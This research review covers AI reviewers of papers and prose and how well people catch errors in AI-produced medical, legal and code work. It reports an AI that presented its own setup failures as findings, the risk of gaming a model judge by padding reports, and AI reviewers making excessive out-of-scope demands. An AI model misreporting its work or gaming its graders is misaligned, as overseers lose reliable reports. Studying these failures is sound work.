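Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution, but software removed the final answer from its comments. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall.

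Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would have been if it had used all the sound feedback, and every model fell short of that estimate. The best models ended 15% to 25% below it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions described earlier.

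Detailed feedback did help. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. The 85.9% is surprisingly low because GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected answer would reach 100% by the fourth attempt. In Jiang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the models often returned to one or two options that had already been rejected.

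Jiang and colleagues then examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. An AI judge attributed 63% to 100% of the failures on each of four tasks to the model not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample. The 100% figures for AIME are based on few failures, because the competition has only 30 problems and most were solved. "Not using" feedback covers both disregarding a correction and accepting it but then making another mistake.

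The researchers could not find the cause. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no more resistant, and neither the familiarity of a topic nor the number of reasoning steps explained the pattern. Different models also got stuck on different questions. To force variety, the researchers had a model generate 25 answers and used software to discard any that it had already tried. Accuracy rose somewhat but remained below the target.

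These models date from early 2025 or before, and results for newer ones are only partly comparable. The high success rate of the fixes in Farrag's experiment suggests that current models have much less trouble than older ones with repairs when the program is short and the reviewer itself has found the fault. The agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions* (2026) had a harder task because they learned only that their work had failed verification, and they repaired at most about half of the failures in one round.

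## Does an audit improve writing and research reports?

An audit can check a report or essay for wrong facts, contradictions, omissions, unsound arguments and weak style. AI reviewers now find many wrong facts and contradictions, but they are worse at noticing what a document leaves out and at judging which faults matter. It is less clear whether their revisions make a text better to read, because many reported gains are in scores that another model assigned.

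### Why omissions are hard to find

A reviewer can check a number against a table or a source, but an omission leaves nothing in the draft to check. Misjudged emphasis can be even harder to catch, because every sentence may be true. If a drug report spends three pages on a mild side effect and one line on a dangerous one, only a reader who knows which effect is dangerous would object.

From one of the psychology papers he altered, Litvak deleted statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. None of the AI systems asked about this, as a careful reviewer would. Litvak compares this with AbsenceBench, a test in which models see a document and a shortened copy and have to identify what was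 removed. Models do badly on it even with both versions, and a reviewer normally has only the shortened one.

Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the same papers three times, and the extra runs found no additional errors. The gain from pooling several systems therefore came from differences between the systems.

### How many known errors do AI reviewers find in papers?

Most studies measuring the share of errors that reviewers find in long documents use scientific papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors that undermined a key claim, and the best reviewer, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of them when it could list ten suspect passages. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on papers about AI. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used real errors that had led to corrections or retractions.

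| Test | Errors | Best share found |
|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* | 713, inserted | 39.1% |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90, inserted in AI papers | 60.0% |
| Litvak | 100, inserted in psychology papers | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Inserted in papers from eight fields | 71.6% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29, real, in mathematics and computer science | 89.7% |

The figures come from different papers, errors and scoring rules, so they don't show how fast reviewers are improving. The last figure is also the least relevant to ordinary prose, because Jayaram and colleagues chose only errors in equations and proofs, which a reviewer can often confirm by working through the mathematics.

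Google's tool, PAT, first divides a paper into segments by theme and gives more computing to the difficult ones. Separate agents then examine each segment with the whole paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. PAT found 26 of the 29 errors, while a single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, but PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The comparison did not give both methods the same amount of computing, and it measured the share of errors found without counting false alarms.

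Google offered an earlier version of PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Over 90% of survey respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML considered it mostly or entirely factual. About 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. The survey received only 857 responses, and authors with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

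How a tool reads a paper can matter as much as which model it uses. Nguyen and colleagues got their best result with OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from their own university. It reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims, which helps it detect contradictions between distant pages. With the same model, GPT-5.5, a single prompt found 59.8% of the errors. The difference was especially large for faulty reasoning, where the single prompt found 36.8% of errors and OpenAIReview found 68.4%. But a more elaborate tool isn't always better. Another system, which assigns agents to separate sections and then filters their comments, found fewer errors than a single prompt with each of the four models used to compare them.

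False alarms remain a problem. In *To Err Is Human*, researchers examined 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 papers. They confirmed 263 (83.2%) but considered only 86 of those substantive. Users of OpenAIReview's public website liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial objections.

Weaker models can be nearly useless for screening. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open models by asking whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals. Some of those articles may well have contained errors, but flagging nearly every article gives an editor little information about which ones do.

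### What 45 scientists thought of AI criticisms

Tests with planted errors can't show whether a reviewer's other comments are worth reading. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' official reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read each manuscript, its supplementary files and its code, and search the web except for the publisher's site.

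The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones on a three-level scale, then judged whether the evidence supported those with at least some significance. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table's last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Met all three standards |
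|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant.

The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit and averaged nearly nine. The limit may have helped the models, because a reviewer restricted to five points will probably leave out typos, though Kim and colleagues regard it as making the test stricter for them. The best human reviewers also produced more useful criticism in total, with 544 comments that met all three standards, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2.

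The importance of a criticism is also partly a matter of opinion. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%.

About 26% of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review of the paper, and 82% of these were correct. For example, the formula and algorithm in a physics paper left it unclear which calculation the researchers had performed, and GPT-5.2 noticed this by comparing the text with the code. The scientist who rated this comment was impressed and said that checking code would take too long to do regularly. Other scientists praised the models for finding statistical problems and mismatches between sections.

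The models also missed many criticisms that human reviewers made. Together, the three models commented on the same part of the paper as a human reviewer in 83% of cases, but made the same criticism in only 46%. They made 59% of the human criticisms that met all three standards. The models' criticisms overlapped with one another much more than human reviewers' did, so a second or third AI reviewer adds less variety than another person would.

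The scientists' written comments identified three common mistakes:

- **Ignoring the customs of a field (54 comments).** GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such information internally and doesn't expect authors to release it.
- **Making excessive demands (46 comments).** The models treated minor limitations as serious or asked for work outside the scope of the paper.
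- **Reporting something as missing when it was there (37 comments).** Claude complained that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its data, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

When an auditor wrongly reports that a draft omits something, the author can easily check the draft, but an author who accepts the report without checking will add a redundant passage. Excessive demands are harder to dismiss because the auditor's objection may be true. An automatic revision could add so many qualifications in response that the main finding becomes hard to see.

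Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark from the 78 papers with suitable reviews, using AI judges in place of the scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 made 39.0% of the best human criticisms, about the same as the older Opus 4.5 (38.4%). Allowing GPT-5.4 to make 15 comments instead of five raised its recall, the share of human criticisms that it also made, from 27% to 42% without lowering its precision, so a short list may leave out good findings. Recall doesn't count valid problems that only the model noticed. The study also didn't test whether acting on the criticisms would have improved the papers.

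### Can models recognize better work than their own?

To audit the quality of its own draft, a model must recognize when the draft could be better. Epoch AI, a research group, tests this kind of judgement on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Every output would still have needed revision or rejection.

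One of GPT-6 Astra's errors shows why checking the facts in a report isn't enough. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the models' response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who compared the report with the data would find that the 22% was right, and would have to ask why the runs had failed to catch the error.

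The November results were similar. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The models often relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A model that rates a cluttered chart above a clear one has no reason to revise the cluttered one, and might even replace the clear one. If asked to review its work again, it would apply the same faulty standard, whereas an example of good work or a specific list of requirements gives it something else to compare the draft with. But examples don't always help. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart after seeing many charts in Epoch's style.

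More capable models may still favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased in this way and were sometimes more biased.

Models seem to favor their own drafts less when the requirements are specific. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model would accept a correction to its own draft after a program had confirmed that the correction was valid. The model decided within the original conversation, and a model from another family made the same decision without that history. In a test with two models, the model that wrote the draft was less likely to accept the correction for four drafts, the other model was less likely for four, and they tied on 19.

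In a larger test of four model families, models rejected about 15% of the valid corrections to their own work. Another model classified the reasons given for 39 rejections. In 38 cases, the reason was that the correction was inadequate or broke something else, and in one it was a preference for the original. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but the balanced acceptance rates in the two-model test are also evidence against a strong bias. Pombal and colleagues likewise found only slight self-preference on most simple writing instructions. Self-preference is probably greater for tasks like Epoch's, where quality is a matter of judgement.

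### Teaching models to revise while they write

Chain-of-Verification (2023), an early method for auditing facts in prose, has a model write a draft, list questions that would test its claims, answer them separately from the draft, and then revise. This separation makes the model less likely to copy its own mistakes.

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve writing more broadly by training models to criticize and revise their drafts as part of their reasoning. They first found that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's score from 24.6 to 73.9 on competition mathematics, but only from 78.2 to 79.1 on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks. The models often checked their work or abandoned a failed approach in mathematics, but mostly planned when writing.

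To create training examples, one model wrote a draft and another scored it against a list of criteria and explained its faults. The writer then restated that criticism as if it had noticed the faults itself, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that", and rewrote the text. The researchers kept a revision only if its score rose, and allowed up to three rounds. They trained small Qwen3 models on 3,000 such examples, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. If the judge considered the finished text at least as good as a reference, the reward was:

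**reward = 0.25 × text score + 0.75 × reflection score**

The text score is 1 if the new text beats the reference and 0.5 for a tie. Each reflection scores +1 if it identifies a real problem and proposes a suitable change that appears in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The reflection score is the average of these values. A text that loses to the reference earns zero, so the model can't be rewarded for impressive self-criticism that leads to a poor result.

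With this training, the 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. Much of that gain came from training in general, because a version that imitated a larger reasoning model and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning reached 80.2, only 3.6 points lower. Examples of the revision process seemed to help. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on the full process scored 80.7, compared with 76.7 for one trained only on the final revised texts.

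R2-Write suggests that a single attempt can have some of the benefits of revision, because the trained model does all its checking before it delivers the text. It doesn't show that a separate audit would improve the result further.

### When another model judges the result

The R2-Write scores came from models. WritingBench uses a specially trained critic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the research reports, and DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the rewards during training. Using different judges for training and testing makes it harder for a model to score well by learning one judge's quirks. But the judges may all reward qualities that human readers don't value, such as a thorough or formal style.

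To check their scoring method, Liu and colleagues asked three experts to review model judges' scores and explanations for 100 texts. The experts agreed with about 90% of them, but they saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree. The texts also came from a model without the new training, so this check can't confirm that readers would notice the improvement.

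Gains are most likely to be inflated when the reviewer and the judge use the same criteria. If both reward reports for discussing limitations, the reviewer can add a paragraph of limitations and the judge will raise the score, even if the paragraph repeats what the report already said. Microsoft's evaluation of Critique, in which GPT-5.2 graded the reports, doesn't rule this out. A stronger test would have readers compare the original and revised texts without knowing which is which, and record new mistakes separately from improvements in style.

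Model scores are easier to trust for faults that someone can check. In an analysis of the revisions that helped R2-Write, 35% of those on research reports and 20% of those on WritingBench corrected facts or logic. Most of the other WritingBench revisions made general improvements in qualities such as clarity and depth.

### Does revision make texts more alike?

AI editing tends to pull different writers towards the same style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examines 86 essays that people wrote and then revised after expert feedback in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. When language models edited the essays instead, all the models shifted them in the same direction. The edited essays were less varied than the originals, and a mathematical measure of meaning placed them in a region that contained none of the human essays.

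Narrow instructions may not prevent this. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, cites research in which even requests for "minimal edits" or "grammar-only" changes could substantially alter the meaning. The edited texts became more formal and impersonal, with far fewer first-person expressions. In a personal narrative, a hesitation may be part of what the writer means, so removing it as weak style can change the content.

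People who revise an AI draft restore only some of the variety found in unassisted writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-written texts to match their own style and also wrote texts without help. The edited texts varied more than the AI drafts but much less than the unassisted texts. A participant's edited text was also closer in style to other people's edited texts than to that participant's own unassisted writing. Participants had added personal touches but left many of the same AI features in place.

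These comparisons measure similarity, not quality. Readers of a technical manual may welcome a uniform style, but it would do more harm to an essay. The comparisons also don't measure how repeated AI revision affects a draft that AI wrote, which has less personal voice to remove. When a human wrote the draft, a reviewer that returns comments instead of a rewritten text lets the author fix a wrong date without accepting changes to every other sentence.

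## How reliably do people catch errors in AI-produced work?

Many organizations rely on a person to check AI-produced work before anyone uses it, but in controlled tests of AI-produced drafts and suggestions, people often let serious errors through, even in their own field. People do bring useful knowledge, such as what the work is for, and in Tao and colleagues' experiment a second look improved people's mathematics answers but barely changed the models' answers.

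### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For someone reviewing an AI draft, approving a wrong dose is an error of commission, and overlooking an allergy because the draft doesn't mention it is an error of omission. Both kinds of error become more likely when the workload is high, the task is complex, time is short or people trust the system.

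*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

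| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions, because the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how well they work with a real product.

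### Rare errors and fluent text

In that experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A good AI system makes serious errors much less often, which probably makes each one harder to catch. Psychologists have found that people searching for something, such as a weapon in a baggage X-ray, miss it more often when it is rare.

Checking also takes more time per error when errors are rare. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error and a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer spends more than eight hours for every error present, and more than 16 hours for every error caught if half are missed. Someone who has just read 60 sound drafts also has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite research that treats over-reliance as partly a rational trade-off between effort and benefit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026)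 describes a test of how an AI reviewer checks drafts after being told how often they are wrong.

Experiments in which errors are common may therefore understate how often people miss errors in ordinary work, although frequent errors can also make people more suspicious. But a high miss rate does less damage when errors are rare. In the example, a reviewer who misses half of the errors still delivers work that is 99.5% correct.

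Fluent text may make errors harder to catch. When a person writes carelessly, wrong facts often come with clumsy sentences and inconsistent formatting, which can warn the reader. But a language model usually writes a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but identifies no study that tested this directly.

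### Physicians who edited AI-drafted replies

Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-written text in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

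On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one of the 20 corrected all four, so the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error, as Medical Economics also reports. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 physicians. Given the average, the misses were spread fairly evenly over the four drafts, so one unusually hard case can't explain the result.

The physicians' opinions of the drafts did not reveal the problem. Ninety percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. However, the study was small, and the physicians were not replying to real patients, whose histories they might have known. They also all worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made writing the replies themselves.

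In a real clinic, a physician can ignore the AI's draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In three trials in working clinics, staff initially used only about 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one of these trials they sent just 2.6% with little or no editing. But heavy editing doesn't guarantee that staff remove an error. In another of the studies, which used invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

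Having experts edit a model's drafts can also work well. In one of the reviewed studies, retina specialists who edited GPT-4 drafts produced better answers overall than specialists working alone or any model tested, and they reported saving time. The study used only 21 questions, and the specialists knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, compared the time spent on 10,679 replies by 52 physicians who received AI drafts and 70 who did not. Drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, but did not significantly change the time spent replying. In one of the groups with drafts, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Five more seconds is little time to check a draft against a patient's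 record, although physicians may also have checked facts while editing.

The study didn't count errors, but it describes one case where a physician clearly improved the advice. A patient wrote about elbow pain, and the draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the draft's friendly first sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

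### Correcting AI-drafted clinical notes

AI "scribes" record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the note for the patient's file. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made with speech recognition.

That result may not apply to notes that a language model has summarized. A speech-recognition error often leaves a wrong or nonsensical word, which stands out to someone who knows what the clinician meant to say. A language model can instead write a clear sentence about something that never happened, or omit part of the conversation without a visible gap. O´Kane and colleagues note that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

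Such errors are also fairly rare. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained invented content and 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts contained information that the notes omitted. About 44% of the invented sentences and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. A clinician would therefore read about 68 sentences for each invented one and about 155 for each serious invented one. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which uses up some of the time the scribe saves.

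Nobody seems to have measured how many errors in AI-scribed notes clinicians catch in ordinary practice. *From authoring to editing* reports that studies of deployed scribes focus on documentation time and workload, and don't test whether physicians review the notes well, or at all. Surveys of clinicians can't fill this gap. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm, but those ratings would miss any error the physician didn't notice.

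### Reviewing code labelled as AI-written

People may review work more carefully if they know that an AI model produced it. To test this, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files. In two of the files, a label attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool, although people had written all the code, before October 2021. The researchers rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one. Any difference therefore came from the label rather than the quality of the code.

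Participants looked at labelled code for about 15 seconds (60%) longer when it was a 25-line passage, and about five seconds (a third) longer when it was six lines with nested conditions. The difference was negligible for simple code. The researchers also measured how far the eye jumped between resting points, because short jumps indicate line-by-line reading and long ones scanning. The jumps were equally long with and without the label. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they only spent more time on it.

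People who trusted AI more expected few logical errors, so they concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager believed that people make more logical errors than AI does, and paid little attention to code labelled as AI-generated unless there was extra time. A reviewer with those priorities would probably approve the incorrect Django patches described earlier, because their faults were in what the code did.

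The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues chose not to measure whether participants found them. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. The label also highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Either feature could have attracted attention without improving the review.

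### What happened to code review at a company that doubled its output

Reviewers in experiments usually have enough time to check the work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues studied a setting where work arrives faster than people can read it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI tools had written about 90% of pull requests.

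Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

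Almost all of the fall in human review came from reviews with comments. The share of pull requests that people approved without comment did not change, but the number of pull requests rose so much that the median reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. People can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that they stopped checking, but they suggest that each change received less attention.

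After the mandate, pull requests with the company's AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones without it. They also received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. The loss of scrutiny affected all code, and came from the volume of work and the decision to let automated review do some of the reviewing.

### Why a stable revert rate doesn't prove stable quality

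Developers revert a change when they undo it after merging, often because it broke something. If weaker review had let more bugs through, one might expect more reverts. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. But a faulty change counts as a revert only if someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the whole change:

**revert rate ≈ share of merged changes that are faulty × share of faulty changes that someone reverts**

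The revert rate can stay the same while quality falls, if people notice a smaller share of the faults. Suppose a company used to merge 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 were faulty, and developers reverted 20 of those. It now merges 3,000, of which 240 are faulty, and developers revert 60. The revert rate is 2% in both cases, but the share of faulty changes has risen from 5% to 8%, and the number of faulty changes left in the code each month has risen from 30 to 180.

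Developers might plausibly revert a smaller share of faulty changes because fewer people have read the code closely. A fault in a rarely used feature may also go unnoticed for months, and by then other code may depend on the change, which makes it easier to fix the fault than to revert the change. He and colleagues estimate that the number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, but the share of pull requests reverted fell because the number of all pull requests rose to 1.8 times its earlier level.

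He and colleagues therefore also looked for later bug fixes. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. They had no data on which files each fix touched, and the test misses bugs that appear later or that someone else repairs. The company may also have attached its AI label to safer changes. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Slower harm, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, would not show up in these measures.

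### Invented citations in court filings

Court records contain many AI errors that a simple check would have caught, but apparently nobody checked. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

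Invented legal cases are easier to catch than the errors missed in the medical studies. A physician may read a draft closely and still overlook a wrong dose, but anyone who looks up an invented case will fail to find it. When one appears in a filed brief, probably nobody looked it up, despite lawyers' professional duties and the threat of sanctions.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how often people skip the check, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented cases lawyers remove before filing. Charlotin explains that it doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. He told Robert that the number of cases is not very large, all things considered.

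The problem also seems to be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. The latest figure may rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, so the decline isn't evidence that people have become more careful.

The errors that remain may be harder for people to catch. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client had no need to give up, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Each kind of mistake needs its own check:

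| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | Looking it up in a database of court records |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A court has overturned the decision | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Software can do the first check for a whole brief at once. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a tool that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its records. The last check requires more than a lookup and depends on a lawyer who hasn't already accepted the draft's interpretation of the case.

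### Does an AI critic help a human reviewer?

An organization can also give the human reviewer an AI assistant that points out possible faults. The reviewer must then judge both the draft and the criticism, either of which may be wrong. Early results were mixed. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that criticizes other models' output. According to a review of earlier work by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but a person working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone.

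A still earlier study, by Dell'Acqua et al., examined business consultants who worked with GPT-4. He et al. cite it for the finding that performance drops on tasks beyond the model's "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary between what it does well and what it does badly. Because the consultants used the model while doing the work, the study didn't isolate an audit of a finished draft and can't show whether they checked the model's output and missed the errors or never checked it.

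Newer studies separate cases where the AI assistant is right from cases where it is wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, met a series of requirements. People working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they adopted most of its correct recommendations and caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unassisted people had judged correctly, but these losses were smaller than the gains.

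Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants, recruited online, saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The help therefore didn't clearly lead people to adopt the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had two answers to choose from, but it didn't reliably help them catch those mistakes either.

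Across the study's wider set of questions, unassisted people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Always choosing the better of the two answers could therefore have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 77.8%. When Xu and colleagues chose between the answers by confidence, accuracy reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were not specialists, and many of the questions were very hard, so experts reviewing work in their own field should have more to contribute.

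### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Whether an AI assistant helps people catch errors can depend on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They also built an AI checker that searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on 280 sentences where the checker had low confidence, the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

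The researchers then tested ten ways of helping people judge the low-confidence sentences. People relied too much on displays that included the checker's verdict and confidence. Showing only search results and quoted passages helped people when the checker was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3%. A quotation saves reviewers the work of searching but lets them judge for themselves whether the passage supports the sentence.

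As people got better at the task with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and displays that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. Assistance that helps new reviewers may therefore need to change or be removed as they gain experience, and a single-session experiment wouldn't reveal this.

### Other remedies for human reviewers

Another approach is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI. It suits yes-or-no decisions better than long drafts, because a reviewer can rate a mammogram independently but can't write a whole report to compare with the AI's. A reviewer of a report could instead start with the list of expected contents, described earlier as a way to find omissions.

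People can miss an AI's mistakes even when they have formed an independent opinion. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who had rated teaching videos themselves judged an AI system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more of the planted false positives (51%) than of the false negatives (40%), which fits the evidence that omissions are harder to spot. But the AI's errors seldom led the experts to make their own ratings worse. They revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% of those revisions went in the wrong direction.

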